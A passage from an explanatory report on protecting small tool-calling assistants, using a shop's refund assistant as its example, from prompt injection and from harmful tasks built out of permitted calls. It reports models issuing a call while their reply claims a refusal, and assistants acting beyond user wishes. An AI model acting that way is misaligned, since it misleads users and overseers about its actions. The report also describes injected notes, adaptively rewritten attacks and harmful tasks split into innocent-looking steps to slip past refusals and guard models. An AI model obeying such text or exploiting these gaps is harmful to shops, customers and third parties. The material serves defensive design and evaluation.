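A special interpreter runs the program, and `ask_model` calls a quarantined model. The note may cause that model to return 2210. But the interpreter records where each value came from, so the developer can write a policy that blocks a refund whose order number depends on customers' notes. That policy would also block the correct refund, because the quarantined model read the same notes to find 1047. *MetaPI* (2026) describes a test that ran CaMeL with its default policy, which allows every call. In that setup, the fixed program is the only protection, and the refund on order 2210 would go through.

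*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has the model write a policy instead of a program. A policy *P* is a list of rules about function names and arguments, and *A*(*P*) is the set of calls it allows. The system's code blocks all other calls. As the task proceeds, the model can propose a new policy *P*′ based on what it has read. A solver, a program that settles logical questions, then checks whether *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). If so, the new policy takes effect automatically because it allows no new calls. If not, somebody has to approve it.

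With GPT-4o writing the policies, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every policy expansion in the test was approved. Only 6% of the policy updates were expansions. When a person reviewed the policies, no attacks succeeded.

However, an attacker can exploit the automatic part. Suppose the first policy allows an 18-euro refund on any order, since the employee didn't give a number. After reading the note, the model proposes to allow only order 2210. The code accepts this change because it only removes permissions. The policy now blocks the correct refund and still permits the attacker's. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

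Two other systems plan ahead in a similar way. IPIGuard has the model draw up a graph of calls before it reads any results. DRIFT has the model write a sequence of calls and a checklist for their arguments, then tries to delete planted instructions from the tools' output. According to *MetaPI*, DRIFT denies every call if the planning step fails, but lets the output through if the deletion step fails.

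In all four systems, code faithfully enforces something a model wrote, which Xu and colleagues call a *security artifact*. They asked whether small models can write good ones. The systems' developers had tested them mainly with large hosted models.

### CapLite: the model proposes, code authorizes

In CapLite, Xu and colleagues' own system, the model does not write any security artifacts. Code derives the rules from the developer's function descriptions and derives the permitted values from the user's request.

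The software first sorts functions into reads and writes by the verbs in their names and descriptions, such as "list" for a read and "send" for a write. It blocks any function it can't classify. It then treats every argument of a write as an authority argument unless the schema marks it as prose, a date or time, or a choice from a fixed list. A web address counts as an authority argument even in a read, because fetching an attacker's page can leak data.

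The software builds a *grounding set* *G*(*q*) from the request *q*. The set contains the email addresses, account numbers, web addresses, dates, quoted phrases and numbers in the request, plus every run of up to eight tokens. A value must exactly match a member of the set, so a request that mentions 100 doesn't permit an amount of 1.

Five components then carry out the request:

1. The **planner** sees only the request and the function descriptions. It lists up to ten calls, and copies each argument from the request or leaves a placeholder. From then on, no component can add, remove or reorder the writes.
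2. The **reader** looks things up with up to ten read-only calls, and may change course depending on what it finds.
3. The **binder** fills the placeholders. Code extracts possible values from the results and, for authority arguments and fixed choices, keeps only those in *G*(*q*). The binder picks one of them, or answers "none" or "ask". It can't write a value of its own.
4. The **composer** writes prose, such as the body of a message.
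5. The **mediator** checks each write just before execution. Every authority argument must be in *G*(*q*), no placeholder may remain, and the call must match its schema. The first failure stops all remaining writes.

Finally, a reporter writes the answer for the user. The mediator is ordinary code, while the same small model does all the other jobs. The design gives two guarantees:

- **Committed writes.** If the planner listed writes *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ, the system executes only *w*₁, …, *w*ₖ for some *k* ≤ *n*, in that order.
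- **Request grounding.** Every authority argument of an executed write is in *G*(*q*), or the user has confirmed it.

Neither guarantee requires the model to recognise or resist an injection.

### A refund through CapLite

A customer writes: "The mug in order 1047 arrived broken. Please refund 18 euros." The planner lists `refund_order(1047, 18)`. Both numbers are in the request, so the mediator lets the call through. CapLite's published verb list includes "pay" and "transfer" but not "refund", so the mediator may refuse every refund unless the shop adds that verb.

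Now the employee asks for 18 euros back on the broken mug in Ms Weber's last order, and the attacker's note is waiting in the database:

1. The planner lists `refund_order($order_id, 18)`, which fixes the function and the amount.
2. The reader calls `list_orders` and reads the note. The note may prompt further lookups, but no writes.
3. Code finds 1047 and 2210 among the results. Neither number is in the request, so the binder has nothing to choose from.
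4. CapLite asks the employee to confirm an order number.

The attacker can no longer get 200 euros. He might still get 18 euros if the confirmation is for order 2210 and the employee clicks without looking. The shop can make this less likely by showing the customer's name and the item from the database beside the order number.

Xu and colleagues tried letting code accept any order whose description matches the request, but rejected this because an attacker can create a record with the matching description. Such attacks succeeded in 23 of 103 episodes, compared with 0 of 104 under the exact rule. For "my last order", the shop can look up the latest order on the customer's account, which a stranger can't influence.

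CapLite trusts the person making the request, so if customer 5 types in order 1048, the number is grounded and only `may_refund` stops the payment. Grounding also doesn't account for what the sentence means. "Refund order 1047, not order 1052" makes both numbers grounded, so a planner that misreads the sentence can refund the wrong order. And if the description of `query_sales` also begins with a reading verb, CapLite treats the function as read-only and doesn't check the SQL, so the shop still needs the restricted database role.

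### The test on fifteen models

Xu and colleagues compared the defences on AgentDojo using the 13 small models mentioned earlier and two larger ones, with 32 and 35 billion parameters. Each defence used the same model for all its parts. They ran 929 attacked episodes per model, or 13,935 in total.

| Defence | What the model writes | Successful attacks | Models with no successful attack | Tasks completed under attack (%) | Tokens per episode |
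|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,322 | 0 | 50.2 | 28,000 |
| Progent | A policy | 676 | 1 | 40.6 | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of calls | 435 | 2 | 35.7 | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A plan and checklist | 214 | 4 | 34.9 | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 12 | 27.2 | 93,700 |
| CapLite | No security artifact | 0 | 15 | 29.0 | 17,100 |

When a defence uses something the model wrote to determine what is allowed, the model's mistakes let attacks through. On Llama 3.1 8B, 33 attacks succeeded with no defence, but 38 succeeded with Progent and 71 with IPIGuard. Under DRIFT, four models had no successful attacks, but they completed fewer than 10% of the tasks, so they were safe mainly because they did very little.

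CaMeL's mistakes usually make the user's task fail instead. On eight models, more than 15% of episodes ended without a program that would run, and on Granite 4.2 8B, 68% did. CaMeL lets the model repair its program up to ten times, which explains much of the token use. Of the 20 attacks that succeeded against CaMeL, 17 were on LFM2.5 2.6B.

Using a larger model would not solve this. Under Progent, the attack success rate rose from 3.0% at 1.7 billion parameters to 14.2% at 32 billion within the Qwen3 family, and from 0% to 12.7% within Gemma 4. The rate also rose with model size under IPIGuard. Without defenses, larger models also followed more planted instructions, and the policies and graphs they wrote for Progent and IPIGuard did not offset this. CaMeL was a partial exception because the larger Gemma 4 models wrote far more programs that ran.

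CapLite's two guarantees rule out nearly everything these attacks attempted, so its zero mainly shows that the code does what the design says. An audit run outside the system checked the logs from 25,452 episodes and found no violation of either guarantee. CapLite still executed at least one write in 24.4% of attacked episodes, close to CaMeL's 26.2%, so it did not reach zero by doing nothing. It also stopped all 168 attempts to make the reader fetch an attacker's web address, 85 of which succeeded without a defence.

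Xu and colleagues then removed one component at a time on eight of the models, which had allowed 1,258 successful attacks in 7,432 undefended episodes:

| Version of CapLite | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0 | 25.6 |
| No mediator | 106 | 31.2 |
| Planner may add writes after reading | 53 | 27.7 |
| Binder may write its own values | 0 | 23.6 |
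| No reporter | 0 | 12.5 |

Even without the mediator, attacks were 92% rarer than with no defence, so most of the protection seems to come from fixing the writes in advance. Planted text can still change the arguments of those writes, so the arguments need checking too. Checking arguments isn't enough on its own, because if the planner can add writes later, an attacker can request one that uses only values the user mentioned.

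### What the security costs

CapLite completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% for undefended models. The average hides large differences:

| Model | No defence (%) | CaMeL (%) | CapLite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 14.2 | 11.1 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 | 12.0 | 14.8 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 56.0 | 7.3 | 28.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 84.4 | 36.5 | 33.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 63.4 | 55.5 | 42.0 |

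A weak model loses little because it couldn't do much anyway, but Qwen3.5 9B drops from 84% to 33%. A developer with a model that good would give up a lot to get the guarantee.

Planning errors, rather than the security check, cause the largest share of the loss. Xu and colleagues sorted 1,046 failures in episodes without attacks. In 43% of them, the planner had listed the wrong writes or too few, usually none. In another 38%, nothing stopped the system but the task still failed, often because the model answered a question wrongly. Tool errors caused 11%. Requests for confirmation, which the test left unanswered and counted as failures, caused 8%. Unlike a CaMeL program, the plan can't repeat a step for each record or branch on a result, which helps explain CaMeL's lead on Gemma 4 12B.

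The shop would probably lose less than these averages suggest. AgentDojo has 74 tools across four environments, and its tasks often take several steps, but a refund with a stated order number and amount needs only one call. All the published results come from AgentDojo. Nobody has tested CapLite on a tool catalogue as narrow as the shop's, or with a model fine-tuned to plan for it.

### Arguments that the rules leave unguarded

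The mediator doesn't check prose, so planted text can influence the body of a message to a valid recipient. It can also change the reporter's answer. One AgentDojo attack aims only to put a certain sentence in the final reply, and Xu and colleagues left it out of the attack count because CapLite isn't designed to stop it.

Dates are also open to attack. Among the 79 arguments of AgentDojo's write functions are 17 that a language model labelled security-relevant but that CapLite's rules don't treat as authority arguments. They include the dates of payments and reservations, the access level for a shared file, and whether a payment recurs. If the planner leaves a payment date open, a hostile document can supply it. An argument with a fixed set of options, such as the access level, has some protection because the binder may use only values from the request. But nothing catches the mistake if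 the planner itself picks "can edit" instead of "can view".

This rule could cause a problem for a developer who uses the earlier safeguard of listing the customer's own order numbers in the schema as the only allowed values. CapLite would then classify the order number as a choice from a fixed list and stop treating it as an authority argument. The shop should label its arguments by hand, which takes a few minutes for four functions.

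### Attacks that fit the task

In most AgentDojo attacks, the attacker requests something the user never wanted. In *Beyond Instruction Override*, Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that distort the user's own task. In one of their 90 cases, a buyer cites a false policy in a dispute so that the assistant refunds $1,074.99 instead of the $899.99 in the order record. The assistant has to issue a refund anyway, so there is no unexpected function call to reveal the attack.

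Progent barely helped. Averaged over five large models, 15.4% of the attacks succeeded with it, compared with 17.0% without a defence. It blocked only 5 of the 64 harmful calls that GLM-5 proposed. CaMeL, with policies that accept amounts and recipients only from trusted fields, let through 1.3% of the attacks. But when there was no attack, the models completed just 13.3% of the tasks with CaMeL, compared with 95.3% without a defence.

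DRIFT's deletion step alone gave a better compromise, with 6.6% attack success and 98.0% of tasks completed. But it relies on a model to recognise hostile text, and Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2.4% of the time when they stated the attacker's goal and 12.1% when they made false statements about the current facts.

CapLite wasn't in this test, but it would have to ask the user to confirm either figure, because the correct amount appears only in the order record. The shop can avoid this confirmation by removing the amount from the function. With `refund_item(order_id, item_id)`, the backend looks up what the customer paid, so a buyer can't change the amount by inventing a policy.

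Such gates also depend on calls with clear arguments. *INFUSE*, the earlier test of planted instructions in computer tasks, also evaluated versions of CaMeL and Progent adapted to free-form commands and found no measurable gain in security. This result applies only to those adaptations.

### Attackers who adapt

Defences that try to recognise hostile text have a poor record against attackers who study them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that tested twelve defences built into or around the model's text. Most had reportedly let almost no attacks succeed, but attacks adapted to the defences broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues warn that defences which check actions have also been tested mostly against fixed attacks.

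One test of Progent used Qwen2.5 7B as both the assistant and the policy writer. An adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine step that already had approval, to try to get the model to widen the policy.

| Condition | Successful attacks (%) | Tasks completed under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8 | 45.2 |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2 | 27.1 |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6 | 25.8 |

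The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentler wording made the assistant itself less likely to obey. They tried only one template, on eight tasks in each of three environments. They did not test any attack that uses only actions already allowed. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a broader test, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote each injection based only on whether earlier versions had worked. Five defences had stopped nearly all the fixed attacks on GPT-4o mini, but the rewritten attacks got past all of them except Progent. The attack success rate against a purpose-built injection detector rose from 0% to 28.0%.

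Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user doesn't name an action, so that the action depends on the text. "Deal with this complaint" is therefore riskier than "refund 18 euros on order 1047". CapLite's planner receives only the request, so it would probably not plan a write for the complaint, and the employee would have to say what she wants.

An attacker can't defeat CapLite's guarantees by rewording, because the mediator never reads the attacker's text. An adaptive attacker would instead look for bugs in the code, unguarded dates, or employees who confirm too quickly. Xu and colleagues wrote two attacks against their own design, but no outside team has published one yet.

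### Letting another model compile the authorization

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) lets a model write the list of permitted calls but keeps hostile text away from that model. Before the task starts, a separate model reads only the user's request and trusted function descriptions. It lists which functions the task needs, how often each may run, and where each sensitive argument must come from. The source can be a fixed value from the request or a named field in the result of a named function. Code checks every call against this list. If the assistant needs something that isn't on it, a second isolated model reviews the proposal.

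The main advantage of ToolFence is that the agent stays useful. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-Max, it cut the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Tasks took 1.63 times as long as with no defence, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL. The checks on arguments matter most, and removing them raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0% on another benchmark.

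GPT-4.1 mini wrote the list in every test, so these results don't show that a small model can do it. A shop could likewise pair a local translator with a hosted model for authorization, but it would then send each request to an outside company. Attacks spread over many steps still succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-Max.

For Ms Weber's refund, ToolFence could require the order number to come from the results of `list_orders`. This rule avoids the confirmation CapLite needs, but order 2210 is in those results too, so the attacker could still receive 18 euros. A function that returns only Ms Weber's orders would prevent that.

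In a separate test of how precisely the list limits calls, Li and colleagues found that ToolFence allowed 5 of 285 unauthorized proposals. All five came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's bank account as that of a new landlord. CapLite would have accepted the account too, because it was in the request. The same problem occurs when an employee pastes a customer's email into the assistant, since every order number in the email then counts as part of her request. The shop can prevent this by giving pasted text its own input field and leaving that field out of the grounding set.

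## What harm remains when every call is permitted?

The shop's backend can verify that an employee may refund order 1047 and that she typed that number herself, but not that she meant that order, that her next message is honest, or that a series of ordinary lookups has an innocent purpose.

### Five requests and four layers

Suppose five people use the shop's assistant on the same day:

- **A threat.** A customer asks the assistant to send a threatening message to a courier, whom customers may contact about deliveries.
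- **The wrong mug.** A customer who bought two mugs wants a refund on the broken one, and the model picks her other order.
- **A subtraction.** A marketing employee subtracts one permitted sales total from another to find what a single customer spent, as in the earlier example.
- **A false reply.** A customer asks whether her refund has gone through. The record shows that the payment failed, but the model replies that the money is on its way.
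- **A fraud in steps.** An employee asks which customers have late parcels, then has the assistant send each of them a polite note with a phone number for compensation. The number belongs to an accomplice.

| Request | Schema | Permission check | Sandbox | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat | Passes | Passes | Passes | May stop it |
| The wrong mug | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A subtraction | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
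| A false reply | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| A fraud in steps | Passes | Passes | Passes | Rarely stops it |

Refusal is the only layer that might stop any of these, and only when the wording of the request reveals the harm. The wrong mug is probably the most common of the five, since even Google's fine-tuned model got about one call in ten wrong on its own test. It is the same kind of failure as the deletions in Leong's trials, which the token allowed but the user hadn't requested.

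A reply can also mislead the user about what the assistant did. *Before Retrieval Begins* tested seven open models of 3 to 12 billion parameters that could fetch web pages. When a model made the call for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal 33.6% of the time. A user who read only the reply would think the model hadn't made the call. The shop can prevent this for refunds by having code write the reply from the payment provider's response.

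### The case for doing without refusal

The argument against refusal is strongest for a front end with few functions and no free text. Suppose the shop replaces `send_message` with `send_update(order_id, template)`, which sends one of six approved texts to the customer who placed the order, and replaces `query_sales` with fixed reports. The developer can then list everything the assistant can do and estimate the cost of most of it.

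Daily limits cap the loss from refunds. If three employees may each refund up to 500 euros a day, an attacker who controls every call the model writes can cost the shop at most 1,500 euros a day through their accounts, however the requests are worded. If that is too much, the shop can lower the limit and know exactly how much it has reduced the maximum loss, which it could not know after training a model to refuse more often.

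Mistakes also cost money. With 100 refund requests a day, a 10% error rate and an average refund of 18 euros, wrong calls would put about 180 euros a day at risk. The actual loss would be smaller, because permission checks and customers would catch some errors. Refusal would prevent almost none of this loss, because a refund on the wrong mug looks harmless.

Even the subtraction problem becomes manageable. The 120 fixed reports in the earlier example make 7,140 pairs, and a program can check them all before the shop switches the function on, flagging any pair whose difference isolates one customer. Combinations of three or more reports need further checks, but their number is still finite.

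The argument seems right for a front end like this. Refusal would add little protection, and the shop would lose a legitimate request with every false refusal.

### What brings the judgment back

The argument fails once the shop restores the `body` field. Nobody can list every message a person might send, and a daily limit of twenty messages still allows twenty threats. The shop also can't sensibly put a price on a threat, because the courier bears the harm.

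Broad functions cause the same problem. An analyst who can write her own SQL queries can ask questions the developer never considered, and whether an answer causes harm may depend on what she does with it.

A conversation can cause harm without any call. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Mistral 7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests. When it made no call, it often answered from its training instead, and 64.5% of those answers were harmful. In total, 67.2% of the requests produced a harmful response, with or without a call. A backend that inspects only calls would have missed most of these responses because the model made no call.

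### Harmful tasks made of ordinary calls

AgentHarm, the benchmark of openly malicious requests, has 110 basic tasks in 11 categories such as fraud and cybercrime, according to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026). Each task needs two to eight of the benchmark's 104 simulated tools.

Rodríguez and colleagues (September 2026) used AgentHarm to compare refusals in chat and in function calls. Besides Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 12B, they tested six models, which refused between 30% and 79% of the harmful requests when asked for the function call. Qwen3 8B refused 54% and Ministral 3 8B refused 45%. Qwen3 32B refused the fewest, at 30%, so choosing a bigger model would not have been a safe remedy.

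A small model that doesn't refuse is about as good at harmful work as at harmless work. Zhang and colleagues measured this in 2025, before they trained their models on AgentAlign. The scores give partial credit for unfinished tasks:

| Model | Harmful tasks refused (%) | Score on harmful tasks it didn't refuse (%) | Score on harmless tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0 | 67.4 | 69.1 |
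| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6 | 52.4 | 53.4 |
| Functionary Small v3.2 (8B) | 52.8 | 45.8 | 45.9 |

These tasks state their purpose openly, unlike the fraud with the late parcels. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested the effect of dividing a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. Its benchmark has 253 tasks, such as altering audit records or stealing data, in a simulated company with databases, file storage and chat. A language model divided each task into about six steps on average. The agents received the steps one at a time, with no memory of the earlier ones.

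Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the complete tasks but only 6% to 17% of the divided ones. Their rate of full success rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh, Qwen3-Coder-30B, is the closest to a front-end model because it uses only 3.3 billion of its parameters at a time. When the tasks were divided, its refusal rate fell from 24% to 2% and its rate of full success rose from 16% to 32%.

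The researchers also ran a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals removed. It refused none of the complete tasks, but it finished none of them. Such a model might still help with a divided task, because dividing a task removes most of the planning, which is the part a small model is worst at. A person who already has a plan may need only a translator that can turn one plain sentence into one correct call.

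A real backend would have stopped some of these attacks. The simulated company offered 335 kinds of action, and the test had no permission check like the shop's. A customer who can call only four functions can't alter an audit record, but an employee whose job includes reading orders and writing to customers has all the access needed for the late-parcel fraud.

### Checking prose before it leaves

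The shop could run a classifier on its own server to check each `body` before the mail server sends it. A customer who replaces the model on his phone can't remove this classifier, and it checks the finished text regardless of how he prompted the model.

Checking text with simple rules takes the least computation. Gupta and colleagues used twenty rules to define an unsafe call in their tests, including some that looked for private data in text arguments and others that looked for words such as "bypass". The full set wrongly flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of the harmless runs, depending on the model. Its miss rate is unknown because the researchers used the same rules to decide what was unsafe. Someone who wants to send a threat can also avoid the listed words.

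Guard models trained to label harmful text cope better with rewording, but they can judge only the text they are given. Kothamasu and colleagues showed each step of their divided tasks to three guard models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, without the rest of the task. The guards labelled about 97% of the steps harmless. People who checked a sample agreed with 95% to 99% of those labels, so the steps did look harmless on their own, and better training wouldn't fix the problem.

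A classifier is therefore much better suited to the threat, where one message contains the whole harm, than to the fraud. None of these tests measured how often a guard model misses a threat or a scam in the text of a function call, so the shop would have to test that with its own messages. The shop can also have fewer messages to check if it uses templates for routine updates and free text only for the rest.

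### Limits that remember earlier steps

Rate limits don't require any judgment about content. If an employee can send only ten free-text messages a day, the accomplice's phone number reaches ten customers instead of a thousand, and an attempt to send an eleventh message alerts a manager. The limit is simple to implement and predictable, but it reduces the fraud without preventing it.

Code can also track where data came from. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals. A planted note makes the assistant copy the raw invoices into a report, which it then offers to send to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and detecting the harm requires knowing how the report was made.

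Their monitor works in four steps:

1. It records each call and its actual effect, and ignores the model's own description.
2. When the assistant writes a file, the monitor marks the file as derived from everything that went into it.
3. Before a call with outside effects, it compares the file's origins with the user's restriction.
4. It returns "allowed", "violation" or "unknown", and the backend blocks the last two.

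The researchers tested the monitor on two small models, with 120 attacked and 120 harmless runs in each condition:

| Model | Unauthorized effects, no monitor | Unauthorized effects, with monitor | Harmless tasks completed, no monitor | Harmless tasks completed, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 | 6 | 104 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | 58 | 7 | 110 | 106 |

In a separate test with Llama, the complete monitor caught 86% of the violations that depended on several steps, while a version without memory of earlier steps caught 20%. The monitor also needs complete records. When some were missing, it blocked so many unknown cases that only 77% of harmless tasks succeeded.

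The shop could use this to keep figures from a staff-only report out of messages to outsiders. But the method works only if someone has stated a restriction, and the shop has no rule against telling customers about late parcels. Kothamasu and colleagues also point out that an attacker can spread the steps over several accounts, in which case a separate history for each account would not show the connection.

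### Asking the user

Asking the customer to confirm is the obvious way to catch the wrong mug, because only the customer knows which one broke. But this works only if people read what they approve, and the evidence suggests they often don't.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most commands are safe, so this rate alone shows little about how carefully users check them. To test that, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and secretly changed one prompt in each session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automatic check, and the testers may have been less careful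 than usual because they weren't working on their own projects. These limitations could more easily account for the low overall rate than for the decline within a session.

Frequent prompts also lead people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of coding assistants damaging files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't give enough information to judge the action, partly because prompts show a command instead of its effect on the files. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) likewise finds that most approval prompts in real products show only a raw command on a single line.

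Better information does help. In a second experiment, Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny twelve actions each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt shows | Harmful actions approved (%) | Legitimate actions approved (%) | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| Also the exact arguments | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
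| Also the user's restriction and a log of every step | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from showing more facts. Stating the combined effect lowered harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of steps, whichever prompt they saw. Real users see far fewer harmful requests than these volunteers did, and would probably pay less attention.

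The shop is in a better position than a coding assistant because a customer sees one question about her own money, and the confirmation sentence described earlier states the whole effect. The backend could add a photograph of the mug. An employee who handles eighty refunds a day is more like Anthropic's tired testers. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them but only 3% of individual commands, so the employee might do better reviewing a list of ten refunds than answering ten separate prompts. This is only a suggestion, because approving a plan is a different decision from approving a command.

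The confirmation also has to come from a person. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) tested assistants that operate a web browser. In all 73 undefended attack runs, text planted on a page led the assistant to approve access that the user's task had never mentioned. Claude Haiku 4.5 still approved access in 7 of 10 attacks after being told the policy. A check in code that compared each approval with the user's stated task stopped every attack. The shop should likewise accept confirmation only from a button that the model can't press. Confirmation doesn't protect the courier, though, because the customer who wrote the threat will confirm it.

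### A larger model behind the small one

A larger model could review the small model's calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewing model that sees the user's messages and the proposed calls, but not the results of earlier calls or the assistant's own explanations. Hostile text in a file therefore never reaches the reviewer directly, and the assistant can't argue for a bad call.

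The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. In the second, the model reasons at length about whatever the first stage flagged.

| Test | Number of actions | Error | Quick stage only (%) | Both stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls by employees | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 52 | Missed | 6.6 | 17 |
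| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8 | 5.7 |

With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. One action the check is meant to block closely resembles the wrong mug example. A user said "cancel my job", and the assistant picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

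The automatic check did better in the later study with 1,053 testers, where it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, but those commands were clearly dangerous. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, used requests that left the scope of the action ambiguous. It found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%, partly because the check didn't cover edits to files in the project.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when harmful calls are rare. Suppose the shop handles 1,000 calls a day, one of them harmful, and its reviewer has the combined error rates of both stages. The reviewer would block about four legitimate calls a day and catch the harmful one on five days out of six. That is tolerable if blocked calls go to an employee, but less so if the customer just gets an error.

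The reviewer also has to be good enough at deciding what is authorized. In a test by Jing and colleagues, Qwen3.5 9B judged both requests correctly in only 4 of 24 linked pairs, compared with 23 for the 27-billion-parameter version. *AgentBoundary* (2026) offers a way to test candidate reviewers for both excessive approval and excessive blocking. It keeps the tools and workflow the same and changes only the facts that make an action authorized or forbidden.

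### Authorization from the user's stated intent

The larger model could instead decide what the user asked for before the assistant acts, and leave the comparison to code. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, call the result an *intent certificate*, a short-lived record of the permitted kinds of action, the objects they may affect, and limits such as an amount. Only the user's own message can authorize anything in it, so an attached document can't add a permission.

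If the employee typed "refund 18 euros on order 1047", the certificate would permit one refund, on that order, of at most 18 euros. The backend hides the other functions from the model and checks the call against the certificate. A refund of 200 euros, or one on order 2210, fails. A matching call may go ahead at once or, if it is risky, wait as a draft for somebody to review.

The design's one firm guarantee is that a certificate can only narrow existing permissions. Whether it narrows them to what the user wanted depends on who or what writes it. Zhu and Wang tested three models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, far larger than a front-end model. The models identified the kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but the objects it could affect in only 18% to 58%.

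In 198 trials with attacks or ambiguous requests, the complete system accepted 40 unsafe drafts (20%) and executed none. Of those drafts, 24 contained an inflated amount that the certificate should have ruled out. The system also completed none of the 108 harmless trials without review, which makes the lack of unsafe executions less impressive. It produced a reviewable draft in 36 of the harmless trials, and most of the rest failed because the model wrote a malformed call.

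Whether an attack succeeds then depends on the reviewer. If people approved those drafts as often as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved harmful actions, between 5% and 11% of the attacks would succeed. This is a rough estimate because the two experiments used different tasks. Zhu and Wang also rescored their recorded trials with stricter limits. Those limits would have removed all 40 unsafe drafts, but they would also have cut the share of harmless trials that produced a draft from 33% to 14%.

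The shop can avoid much of this difficulty because its requests are simple. Code can copy an order number and an amount from a sentence more reliably than a model can describe them, as CapLite does. In Zhu and Wang's tests on 176 artificial requests, plain rules identified the affected objects correctly 90% of the time, though the researchers wrote both the rules and the requests.

An intent certificate would help with the wrong mug if the customer gave an order number, and it would stop a planted note from adding a message to the plan. It would not stop the threat or the late-parcel fraud, because in both cases the certificate accurately records the intention the user states, and the call matches it. CapLite has the same limit, since it leaves the text of a message unconstrained. To stop the threat and the fraud, somebody has to judge what the message says or what the employee is really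 trying to do.
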